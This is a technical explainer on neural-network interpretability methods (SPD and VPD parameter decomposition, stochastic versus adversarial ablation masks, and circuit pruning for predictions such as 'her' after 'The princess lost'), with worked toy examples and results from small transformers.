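A weakness of the importance-minimality loss is that it assigns the same penalty whether one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs on different inputs or two subcomponents do one job each. VPD adds a second penalty, which is larger for one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens than for two that each matter on a quarter.

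### Gaming the importance values

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn against training on causal importance masks. They write that this makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial in practice, but would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation. They use these masks only to check a decomposition trained by other means.

The simplest way to game the loss is to encode the right output in the size of the mask. Suppose a subcomponent always adds 10 to the output, and the right output on some input is 3. If g is used directly as the mask, a predictor with access to the whole input can set g to 0.3, and the masked network returns exactly 3. On an input where the right output is 7, it can set g to 0.7. The predictor is then computing the answer, and the subcomponent only supplies a number to scale. Stochastic masking prevents this by sampling the mask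 between g and 1, so when g is 0.3 the output can be anywhere from 3 to 10.

Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 would not prevent the other trick, which uses the choice of subcomponents. Consider a matrix that returns any two-dimensional vector unchanged. A faithful decomposition needs two subcomponents, one for each coordinate, and both matter on nearly every input. An unfaithful one could have eight subcomponents, each returning only the part of the vector along one direction, with the directions spaced 22.5 degrees apart. On each input, the predictor keeps only the subcomponent whose direction is closest to the vector's, so one subcomponent is active instead of two. The output is then wrong by at most 20 per cent of the vector's length, and adding more directions would make the error as small as one likes.

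The eight subcomponents add up to four times the original matrix, so the decomposition also needs two fillers, each multiplying one coordinate by −3. Causal importance masking always removes the fillers, but stochastic masking leaves random amounts of them and of the seven other directions in place. For an input of length 1 along one of the directions, the mean squared error rises from 0 with causal importance masking to 1 with stochastic masking, the same error as returning zero. The honest decomposition has no error with either kind of masking.

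Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, a lookup table with a separate component for every training example, each built only to give the right output on that example. One could construct it without looking inside the network. A final component makes up the difference from the original weights. To prevent computation from being hidden in such a component, VPD assigns a fixed causal importance of 0 to whatever remains of a matrix after subtracting its subcomponents. Training therefore masks this remainder too and penalizes any effect it has on the output.

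### The toy pairs under random removal

Random partial removal reveals cancellation because independent masks rarely remove two components by the same amount. In the cancelling pair, the score is 2 + 3a − 3b. If both components have g = 0, causal importance masking sets a = b = 0, so the score stays at 2 and the error is 0. Stochastic masking draws a and b independently, each with variance 1/12, so a − b has mean 0 and variance 1/6. The mean squared error is therefore 9 × 1/6 = 1.5.

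This error is zero only when both importance values are 1. If both equal g, the error is 1.5 × (1 − g)². With a penalty of λ × g for each component, the error plus the penalties is lowest at g = 1 − 2λ/3, or 0.98 for λ = 0.03. Causal importance masking with the same penalty would leave both values at 0. Keeping only A, with g = 1 for A and g = 0 for B, gives an average error of 3, twice the error with neither kept.

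In the backup pair, where the score is 4 × max(c, d), setting both importance values to 0 gives a mean squared error of about 2.7. Raising either one to 1 removes the error. Unless the penalty is very large, training should therefore mark one component as important and the other as unimportant, and which is which may depend on where training starts.

This improves on single removal, which credits neither C nor D. It also shows how causal importance differs from the usual idea that an output depends on its causes. If C has g = 1, removing C alone still leaves the score at 4, because D takes over. C counts as important only because the method can also remove D. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that in a network that repairs itself, a subcomponent may be causally important for an output that does not depend on it.

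### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew in advance. The simplest network compresses five inputs into two numbers and is trained to recover the inputs from them. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the network's weight matrix. Five came to match the matrix's five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero.

| Network | Expected pieces | What SPD found |
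|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs squeezed into 2 numbers | 5 | 5, with 0.993 of the true length on average |
| 40 inputs squeezed into 10 numbers | 40 | 40, with 1.010 of the true length |
| The 5-input network with an extra matrix that changes nothing | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons in one layer | 100 in the input matrix | 100 |
| 102 functions computed by 51 neurons in three layers | 102 across the input matrices | 102 |

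In the first three networks, the subcomponents' directions matched the true columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000. APD's components were only about 0.9 times the correct length on the first two networks, and APD failed on the third.

The third network also tests for *feature splitting*, the tendency of some methods to find finer pieces when they have more pieces available. The extra matrix returns its two-dimensional input unchanged, as in the example with eight directions. SPD split this matrix into only two subcomponents, which add up to the original, although it had capacity for more.

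The 100 functions are harder to identify because the network has fewer neurons than functions and spreads each function over several neurons. SPD found one subcomponent of the input matrix for each function, with nearly the same neurons and weights as the network uses. In the one-layer case, SPD started with 100 subcomponents, so it could not have found more. The three-layer case is better evidence because SPD started with 500 and used 102.

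The output matrix of the one-layer network is a less clear test because the researchers did not know the right answer beforehand. APD split it into about 100 pieces, one for each function. SPD found 50 that were active together on every input, which suggests a single block that passes on all the neurons' outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to its choice of k. They also report that results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were systematically a little too large, for reasons they could not explain.

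### Splitting caused by negative masks

The results also depended on the weight of the importance-minimality loss. Several subcomponents responded to the same input when the weight was too low. When it was too high, the block in the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent for each function, and many of these also had small importance values for other functions. This looked like a serious problem, since the method is supposed to avoid such splitting.

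Most of it came from how the predictors handled raw outputs below zero. A sharp cut-off at 0 has no slope below 0, so a predictor whose raw output fell below zero could get stuck there. To avoid this, SPD used a slope of 0.01 below 0. A raw output of −5 therefore gave an importance of −0.05, and the mask could be slightly negative. A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's contribution instead of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues had considered this harmless, reasoning that if a subcomponent is irrelevant, one should usually be able to scale it below zero as well as to zero.

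While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. They now set these masks to 0 when running the network and use the small slope only when computing the gradient. This largely eliminated the spurious splitting, so the splitting was mostly due to a fault in the implementation and is little evidence against random removal itself.

### An induction model and GPT-2 small

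In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first had to change the predictors, because a predictor that sees one token at a time can give the same importance to both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". They added a small attention network so that each prediction could use the other tokens and their positions.

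Their first model has two attention layers with one head each, and performs *induction*, which means continuing a repeated pattern. A special token appears once in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In the known solution, the first layer marks the token that followed the special one, and the second layer finds the marked token and copies it.

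SPD found this circuit using one subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices (queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies). The second layer also needed one for queries and one for keys, but 11 for values, about five of which were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think one direction is not enough for the second layer's values because the layer has to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

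They also tested what the first layer's subcomponents do by leaving out the position information before computing the query. Attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09, which supports their reading that the layer finds the previous token by position. The match is weaker inside the model, where the first layer's attention pattern had a KL divergence of 0.385 from the original, compared with 0.002 for the second layer. Since training counted only the prediction at the final token, some of this difference may lie at positions that do not affect the answer.

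They decomposed GPT-2 small over just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and only 96 subcomponents were active. Three in the first MLP layer were specific to one athlete: two responded to parts of Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Removing either athlete's directions from the original model made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other athlete's sport. After the edit for Woods, the model still output his name when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

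The edits are good evidence that these directions help connect the names with the sports. The count of 96 is weaker evidence about how much of the model is used for the sentences, because with only two examples, many subcomponents are idle and training can build a new, smaller circuit in them. Christensen and Smith tried to limit this problem by masking random subsets of the matrices. They also point out that a head whose query and key subcomponents are all inactive still works by spreading its attention evenly, so the count can miss heads that are in use.

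Their training also included a loss that uses the importance values as masks, because it is less noisy and helps training converge. The VPD paper warns about this loss. The stochastic losses used alongside it make it harder to game, but their very low reported output error for the induction model, 0.0001, was measured with the same masks, so it is not an independent check.

### Average and worst-case error

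Stochastic masking would enforce mechanistic faithfulness if training reduced the average error to exactly zero. In practice some error always remains, and the average can be small even when a few combinations of masks cause large errors.

This happens if the backup pair is expanded to 30 interchangeable components, so that the score is 4 times the largest of 30 masks. If all 30 have g = 0, at least one random mask will almost always be close to 1, so the mean squared error is only about 0.03. Setting every mask to 0 reduces the score to 0 and gives a squared error of 16, which is 496 times the average. With an importance penalty of λ = 0.05, training would still list all 30 as unimportant, because keeping even one would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the average error. Causal importance masking would reveal this mistake, although it misses the cancelling pair.

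Drawing more random masks would not help much. The chance that all 30 masks fall below one half is 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion, and a real decomposition has thousands of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random masks could do worse than random guessing when an optimizer chose the masks.

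## Adversarial sampling of ablations

VPD searches for rare but damaging combinations of removals. It keeps SPD's random masks and adds a second set, which an optimizer called the *adversary* adjusts to change the output as much as possible. Goodfire describes this as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the importance network's choices among them.

### How the adversary chooses masks

The masks come from the same formula as in stochastic masking:

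m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the subcomponent's causal importance and r lies between 0 and 1. The adversary replaces the random r with a value found by *gradient ascent*:

1. Run the masked network and measure the KL divergence between its output and the original network's.
2. Calculate how a small increase in each r would change this divergence.
3. Move every r in the direction that raises the divergence.
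4. Reset any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1, then repeat.

VPD then trains the subcomponents and the importance network to lower the divergence under these masks. The adversary can't ablate a subcomponent with g = 1, because its mask is 1 for any r.

The cancelling pair, whose score is 2 + 3a − 3b, is a small example of this process. If both importance values are 0, each mask equals its r, and the squared error is 9(a − b)². Suppose the adversary starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 and moves each value by 0.1 times its slope.

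| Updates | a | b | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 3.38 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1 (reset from 1.61) | 0 (reset from −0.51) | 5 | 9 |

If b had started above a, the search would have ended at a score of −1, which also gives an error of 9. Random masks give an average error of only 1.5.

Training then uses the masks in the last row. A has r = 1, so changing its importance value would not change its mask. B has r = 0, so raising its importance from 0 to 0.1 raises its mask to 0.1 and lowers the score from 5 to 4.7. Training therefore raises the importance of B. If the search ended at −1, training would raise the importance of A.

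The largest possible error is 9(1 − g)², where g is the smaller of the two importance values. Marking only one component as important therefore doesn't reduce this error, since the adversary can still remove the other. With a penalty of 0.03 × g for each component, the sum of the error and the penalties is lowest when both values are about 0.997, so the decomposition has to keep both A and B.

### Why every combination has to be safe

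One could object that this is too demanding. If removing A and B together leaves the output unchanged, an explanation that omits both reproduces the output, and nobody has to remove only one of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply with the example of a lookup table, in which each component is important only on the one training input it was built for. The table still reproduces the network's output exactly on each training input when the components that are unimportant for that input are removed, but it explains nothing about how the network computes that output.

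Suppose the network doubles its input using a single weight of 2, and there are 1,000 training inputs. The lookup table then has 1,000 components with a weight of 2 and a filler with a weight of 2 − 2,000 = −1,998. On each training input x, the one important component gives the correct output, 2x. If another of the 1,000 components is also left in place, the output is 4x, and if the filler is left in place instead, it is −1,996x. The table also has no component for inputs outside the training data, although the network doubles any number.

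The lookup table passes if the test removes all the unimportant components together, and fails if the test leaves some of them in place. Random masks would also expose it, so this example supports the stricter requirement but doesn't show that an adversary is needed. An adversary is useful because the average error can be small even when the worst-case error is large, as with the 30 interchangeable components.

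### Merging explanations

The stricter requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. Let S₁ be the set of important components on input x₁, and S₂ the set on x₂. Mechanistic faithfulness implies that

- on x₁, the network gives about the same output with S₁ alone as with S₁ and S₂ together;
- on x₂, it gives about the same output with S₂ alone as with S₁ and S₂ together.

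This follows from the definition. Any component in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so putting it back must leave the output on x₁ about the same. The same holds for any number of inputs. If the merged set eventually contains every component, it is the original network.

Explanations that pass only the weaker test may fail when merged. Suppose A and B cancel on x₁, while only A is active on x₂ and does something useful there. Naive masking would leave both out of the circuit for x₁ and put A in the circuit for x₂. The merged circuit then contains A without B, so the score on x₁ is 5 instead of 2. Merging two entries from the lookup table fails in the same way, giving 4x on both inputs.

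Bushnaq and colleagues hope that researchers can start with circuits for single predictions, merge them into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and work up to the whole network. They don't know how much robustness merging requires, or whether their decomposition has enough. Merging should require less robustness than the full definition does, because it only restores whole components, in groups that other inputs use. They suggest that a better adversary might concentrate on such groups. Merging the circuits for many inputs and measuring the outputs would be a more direct test.

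### The training procedure

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model. Each training step used 64 passages of 512 tokens and went roughly as follows:

1. Run the original model, and use the importance network to predict g for every subcomponent at every token.
2. Update the adversary's r values twice.
3. Run the model with adversarial masks and again with random masks, each time masking only a random selection of the matrices.
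4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to lower the total loss, and use the same calculation to update r a third time, in the direction that raises the adversarial error.

Three updates per training step are too few for a thorough search, so the values of r persist from one step to the next. There are about 1.3 billion of them, one for each combination of subcomponent, place in the batch and token position. At the learning rate used, 0.01, each update moves a value by about 0.01, so it needs about 33 training steps to go from one end of its range to the other. The text at each place changes at every step, so in that time the value is updated on about 33 different passages. This probably favours masks that do damage on many inputs over masks that work only because of a peculiarity in one.

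The example with 30 interchangeable components shows why persistence helps. The score depends only on the largest of the 30 masks, so only that mask has a nonzero gradient. Each update therefore mainly lowers that one mask. Three updates from a fresh start would hardly change the score, but a persistent adversary could lower all 30 masks over many training steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that training might trap a persistent adversary at a choice that no longer does much harm. In the cancelling pair, for example, if the adversary keeps A and removes B, training raises the importance of B to almost 1, and the error almost disappears. Removing A would now cause an error of about 9, but the slopes still push the adversary towards keeping A. It therefore never removes A, and A's importance can remain at 0. This is less likely when each place in the batch has its own values, since some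 of them will start with b above a. Random masks also help because they sometimes remove A.

For evaluation, VPD therefore starts a new search on every batch and gives the adversary more updates. As a rough rule, the number of updates times the step size should be about 2, enough to cross the range from 0 to 1 twice. Evaluation also uses a single r for each subcomponent across the whole batch, so the adversary cannot exploit noise in individual inputs.

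At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.24 with random masks and 0.57 with the persistent adversary. In evaluation, a fresh adversary reached 0.93, so the training adversary probably missed some damaging masks. Training also masks only some of the matrices at a time, which may explain part of the gap.

### The five losses

VPD minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | Weight | Purpose |
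|---|---|---|
| Output error with adversarial masks | 0.5 | Preserve the output under the worst masks found |
| Output error with random masks | 0.5 | Stop training from stalling early or neglecting the average case |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | Make few subcomponents important on each token |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Split up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs |
| Size of the leftover weights | 10,000,000 | Make the subcomponents add up to the original matrices |

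The importance-minimality loss sums gᵖ, where g is a subcomponent's importance, and VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss at p = 2 and about 0.40 at p = 0.4. The loss is easier to optimize when p is high. Lowering p brings it closer to a count of the important subcomponents, because even a small importance then adds substantially to the loss.

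Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency loss after finding subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, often one when their activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of gᵖ over all N tokens in the batch. The loss is then

(s / N) × log₂(1 + s)

In a batch of 32,768 tokens, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on half the tokens contributes 7.0. Two subcomponents that each matter on a quarter of the tokens together contribute 6.5, so splitting the jobs has a small advantage. Information theory roughly justifies the logarithm, because errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more predictions, so describing it well enough takes more bits. But the authors chose the formula largely by experiment, and they are not confident it is the best.

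Neither minimality loss protects against a lookup table. In the doubling example, the lookup table and the faithful decomposition each have one important component per input, so their importance losses are equal. The frequency loss is about 10 for the faithful decomposition but 1 for the lookup table, since each table entry matters just once. The lookup table is the worse choice only because of its output errors.

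The weight of 10 million in the last row multiplies the average squared leftover, which was only 0.0000024 at the end of training. This term still contributed about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues say its exact weight matters little. The total loss is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a decomposition, and they recommend watching the error under a fresh adversary and the number of important subcomponents per token.

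### Training without the adversary

To see what the adversary contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a control decomposition that was identical except that it left out the adversarial loss. They compared the cross-entropy of the two masked models at different values of r. Adversarial training greatly improved the cross-entropy when r was small, that is, when the masks were close to the importance values and the unimportant subcomponents were mostly removed.

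Random masks almost never test this region, just as they almost never remove all 30 interchangeable components together. The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, and the average of 38,912 random draws is almost always between 0.495 and 0.505.

Causal importance masking is the case where r is 0, so each mask equals the importance value. Training against an adversary therefore seems to help even on this weaker test, which VPD never trains on directly. However, the comparison is between only two training runs, and better performance at low r doesn't show that the subcomponents are closer to the network's real mechanisms.

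### Pruning for a single prediction

VPD's importance network finds the subcomponents that matter for the model's full output at every position in a passage. There are usually hundreds of these, even for a simple prompt. A researcher who wants to know why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" doesn't need the ones that affect only other predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues find a smaller set by learning new importance values for one prompt:

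1. Run the importance network on the prompt, and list the subcomponents with an importance above 0 at each position.
2. Freeze the model and the subcomponents. Give each listed subcomponent an adjustable importance value, starting from the network's prediction, and fix all the others at 0.
3. Mask the model both randomly and adversarially, and measure the cross-entropy for "her" at the position of "lost".
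4. Adjust the new importance values to lower this error plus a penalty on importance, and repeat.

The search usually converges within a few hundred steps, though the princess example ran for 2,000. At each step the adversary made four updates with a step size of 1, the full width of its range. The circuit consists of the subcomponents whose importance stayed above 0, and in this example there were 150.

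During pruning, the adversary controls only the subcomponents on the list, and the rest get random masks. In evaluation, sharing r across a batch stops the adversary from fitting its choices to one input, but pruning uses only one input. If the adversary controlled every subcomponent, it could add up small accidental effects from thousands that the model hardly uses on the prompt. Because its control is limited, the search may miss damaging combinations involving subcomponents that the importance network wrongly marked as unimportant.

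The choice of error also affects which subcomponents end up in the circuit. Suppose the score in the cancelling pair is the logit for "her". To lower it, the adversary removes as much of A as it can and leaves B fully in place. Raising A's importance improves the worst case, but raising B's doesn't affect it, so the penalty pushes B's importance to 0. The circuit then contains A but not B. Every permitted mask gives a score between 2 and 5, so the prediction can become stronger than in the intact model but never weaker.

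A circuit found this way therefore shows what supports a prediction, but can leave out subcomponents that work against it. If the error were KL divergence, both A and B would have to stay, because a score of 5 also differs from the original. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest KL divergence as an alternative, but use cross-entropy in their case studies.

In a LessWrong post, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the graphs produced by pruning with and without an adversary, and concluded that pruning needs one. This holds even though the subcomponents are already fixed, which gives the search much less freedom to construct a false explanation than the original training had. They say the result casts some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find, since those methods remove components at random or all together.

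### Cost and targeted decomposition

VPD took between four and five times as much compute as training the original model, based on a rough count of the matrix multiplications. It ran for 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. Each step included four forward and backward passes through the masked model, three of them for the adversary, plus a pass through the importance network, which is much larger than the original model. Deeper models may need more adversarial updates per step.

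Decomposing only what the model uses for a particular kind of text takes less compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* suggests, with its decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences, that running the usual method on a few examples does not do this reliably. Activations on a narrow set of examples vary in only some of the possible directions. The method doesn't constrain what the subcomponents do in the other directions, so removing one can have unpredictable effects on other text.

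Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, fix this by training on two streams of text at once, one of target examples and one of ordinary training text. Each matrix also has a leftover component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents.

| | Target text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover component | The adversary can remove any amount | Always fully in place |
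| Unimportant subcomponents | Adversarial and random masks | Random masks |
| Penalty on importance | Normal | Doubled |

The subcomponents have to produce the output on target text without the leftover, but on other text the leftover can produce it without adding to the penalty. Any mechanism that the target text never uses therefore ends up in the leftover. The penalty also discourages subcomponents from interfering with the output on other text unless the model uses them there.

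In the toy network that computes 100 functions, targeting three of the inputs recovered exactly three subcomponents in the input matrix. The search took about 500 steps instead of 2,500, and worked with as few as five available subcomponents.

The main demonstration used the same four-layer language model as VPD and targeted CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. The decomposition found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7 per cent of the compute. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. Some subcomponents were specific to CSS, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual ones made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

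The 7 per cent figure fairly indicates what a researcher interested only in CSS would save, but it doesn't measure the benefit of targeting alone, because the run also saw a quarter as many tokens as the full decomposition and its importance network had about a tenth as many parameters. Decomposing a model one domain at a time would soon erase the saving, since 14 runs of this size would use about as much compute as the full decomposition.

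The number of subcomponents should also be interpreted with caution. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model when they targeted only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same two prompts. This is partly because two subcomponents in the same matrix can merge into one if they are always active together, in constant proportions, on the target text. A very narrow target therefore makes the computation look simpler than a broad one does. The target also determines how much of a mechanism the method can recover. In one toy network, a single target input revealed only one direction of a two-dimensional mechanism, while three inputs revealed all of it.

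Better evidence that the subcomponents are real comes from editing a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. The model normally completes the import prompts for numpy and pandas with "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents specific to these prompts and swapped their output directions, with some rescaling. The edited models then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and their predictions hardly changed on most other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, and training had not optimized for such swaps. But memorized three-word sequences are an easy case, and they expect edits to general knowledge to be harder.

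They also looked for backup mechanisms hidden in the leftover component. If a subcomponent has a backup there, removing the subcomponent should harm the isolated circuit but barely affect the full model, where the backup is still present. They checked this test on a toy network in which either of two attention layers could copy a token. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, much as if training had kept only one of the pair. With the same test, they found no sign of missing mechanisms for the two import prompts, but preliminary evidence of some for CSS. The test works only for subcomponents whose backup compensates almost completely, so it can't rule out other missing mechanisms.

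## The masking methods compared on one language model

A fair comparison of masking methods needs the same network, components and prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues came close with the model they decomposed using VPD. They scored the decomposition under several kinds of mask, then pruned it for single predictions with and without an adversary choosing the masks. The circuits found without the adversary had less than a tenth as many subcomponents as those found with it. They gave the right word a high probability, but not when the adversary chose the masks.

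### Average scores on ordinary text

The model is a transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and 67 million parameters. It was trained to predict text from the Pile, a large public collection of writing and code. VPD used only about 10,000 of its 38,912 subcomponents. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above 0 at each token position, about 2 per cent of those in use.

The table shows the model's cross-entropy on held-out text under different masks. Every row except the first leaves out the small part of the original weights that the subcomponents don't capture.

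| Masks | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks at 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic: random between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| The importance values themselves | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

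The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same cross-entropy. This share falls steeply at first because late training improves a model very little. With the importance values as masks, the model predicts about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training.

Stochastic masks do less harm here than causal importance masks because they keep, on average, about half of each unimportant subcomponent. Under most of the masks, the model generates text much like the original model's. The text is not complete nonsense even after 20 steps of adversarial search, though longer searches do far more damage.

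The kind of mask seems to matter little in these averages, but they all use a single set of importance values, which VPD trained with stochastic and adversarial masks. The choice matters much more when the masks also determine which subcomponents a search keeps.

### Predicting "her" with 6, 14 or 150 subcomponents

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost" and "his" a probability of 0.512 after "The prince lost". Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the decomposition for each prediction in three ways, by learning new importance values under causal importance masks alone, under stochastic masks alone, and under stochastic and adversarial masks together. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun under each kind of test mask.

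| Prompt and masks used in pruning | Subcomponents | Causal importance masks | Stochastic masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, causal importance | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Princess, stochastic | 14 | – | – | Below 0.0005 |
| Princess, stochastic and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, stochastic and adversarial | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

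The six subcomponents form two paths. Four of them carry the information that the subject is female. Two of these, in layer 0's MLP, respond to "princess", and the other two, in layer 3's attention, move this information to "lost". The remaining two subcomponents, in layer 2's MLP, respond to "lost" as a verb and make an object pronoun more likely.

At least part of this account holds in the full model. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the attention subcomponent that writes the female information at "lost", the model's top prediction changed to "his".

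However, the adversary reduced the probability of "her" more than a thousandfold, even though it could fully remove only subcomponents outside the six. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to raise "her" but do not suppress other pathways that favour different words. Causal importance masking removes those pathways, so the circuit scores well even though it does not suppress them.

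Stochastic masks did not reveal the problem either. The six-part circuit scored 0.969 with random amounts of the other subcomponents in place, higher than with all of them removed or all of them present. Random draws weaken the subcomponents that promote "her" and those that suppress it by similar amounts, whereas an adversary can remove only the ones that promote it. Pruning with stochastic masks alone produced a 14-subcomponent circuit that failed just as badly.

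The small circuit also leaves out the step that directs attention to particular tokens. None of its six subcomponents belongs to a query or key matrix, so under causal importance masks each head spreads its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". The circuit still works because its only value subcomponent is at "princess", so there is nothing else to copy. The 150-part circuit does include a key subcomponent at "princess", which is part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token. A pruned pronoun circuit in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, from a different kind of model, had the same omission.

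On a new prompt, "The lady lost her crown", the same six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895 under causal importance masks, so the circuit does not depend on the word "princess". But under stochastic masks the probability was only 0.275. Random removal can therefore reveal a weakness on a slightly different prompt that it does not reveal on the prompt used for pruning.

### What the "prince" circuits add

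Pruning with causal importance masks also left six subcomponents for the "prince" prompt. They were enough to predict "his" but were not robust to an adversary.

The two large circuits overlap considerably. Of the 150 subcomponents in the "princess" circuit, 95 appear at the same token position in the "prince" circuit, including those that connect the verb "lost" to an object pronoun. The subcomponents that carry the female information are absent from the "prince" circuit, as expected.

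The small circuits make the same two prompts look less alike. In the large "princess" circuit, the path from "lost" starts in layer 0's MLP and continues through layer 2's. The six-part "princess" circuit keeps only the layer 2 part of this path, and the six-part "prince" circuit keeps only the layer 0 part. Someone comparing the small circuits could wrongly conclude that the model handles the verb differently for princes and princesses, because each search kept a different part of the same path.

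Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the "princess" prompt with only the six "prince" subcomponents, and the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts this. This run is weak evidence because it removed almost everything from the model. They have better evidence from removing the female-information subcomponent from the full model, which also led to "his".

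### Closing an angle bracket

The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Pruning with an adversary kept 158 subcomponents for this prediction, and pruning with causal importance masks kept 14. The 14-subcomponent circuit predicts ">" correctly under causal importance masks but fails completely under adversarial ones.

In the larger circuit, information about the open bracket reaches "v" through attention in layers 1, 2 and 3. Layers 1 and 2 work partly in sequence, with layer 1 bringing forward some information about the bracket that helps layer 2 attend specifically to an opening delimiter. The path that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through the 14-part circuit uses layer 2's attention but not layer 1's.

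They then tested whether layer 1's attention matters. The larger circuit contains five of its output subcomponents at "v". Removing the layer's output subcomponents at this position from the otherwise intact model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed them from the 158-part circuit, the probability was only 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 under causal importance masks.

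This is the paper's most direct evidence that naive masking can mislead. Both scores come from the same circuit with the same subcomponents removed, so differences in circuit size or pruning settings cannot explain the gap between them. Ablating the subcomponents from the full model provides a reference point that doesn't depend on any learned mask. It shows that the prediction depends on them, whereas causal importance masking makes them look dispensable.

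The result is stronger evidence against causal importance masking than for adversarial masking. An adversary lowers scores whatever the researcher has removed, so a low adversarial score would match the full model's behavior whenever a removal does serious damage. Testing adversarial masking also requires a case where the removal is nearly harmless and the adversarial score doesn't fall much. Layer 3 could be such a case because the full model can lose nearly all of that layer's selected attention outputs with little harm, but the paper doesn't report the circuit's adversarial score after the same removal. It also doesn't report the bracket circuit's adversarial score before any removal, so the size of the drop to 0.021 is unknown.

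It is also unclear what the layer 1 subcomponents contribute. After their removal, the model's top prediction was the end of the text, with a probability of 0.056, so it no longer strongly predicted any token. Removing layer 2's attention outputs had a more specific effect. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still tended to predict a closing bracket, but no longer the right kind. Layer 2 therefore seems to carry information about the type of bracket, while layer 1 may partly supply something that later layers need on any text.

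A footnote to *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a similar difficulty. There, jacob_drori ranked a model's nodes by how much damage removing each one did, then checked how many of the top 20 or so appeared in the pruned circuits. Every circuit checked did poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input, and jacob_drori suspects they only keep activations within their normal range. Whether such nodes belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain, as with the "bias" subcomponent in layer 3.

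Layer 1 may not be the best layer for this test either. Only 848 of its subcomponents are in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues call its decomposition "somewhat pathological". This could affect how we interpret the five subcomponents, but it does not explain why two kinds of mask lead to opposite conclusions about them.

### How much the pruning settings explain

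The difference in size between the circuits is harder to interpret, because Bushnaq and colleagues varied both the masks and the weight of the penalty on importance.

| Prediction | Weight with causal importance masks | Weight with an adversary | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 1.0 | 0.09 | 6 and 150 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 1.0 | 0.05 | 6 and 160 |
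| ">" after "< u , v" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14 and 158 |

A higher weight increases the penalty for keeping each subcomponent, so the masks alone don't explain the gap of 6 to 150. A rough estimate of the weight's effect starts from the penalty, which sums the importance values, each raised to the power 0.3, and averages the sum over the prompt's six tokens. At a weight of 0.09, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 adds 0.09/6 = 0.015 to the weighted penalty.

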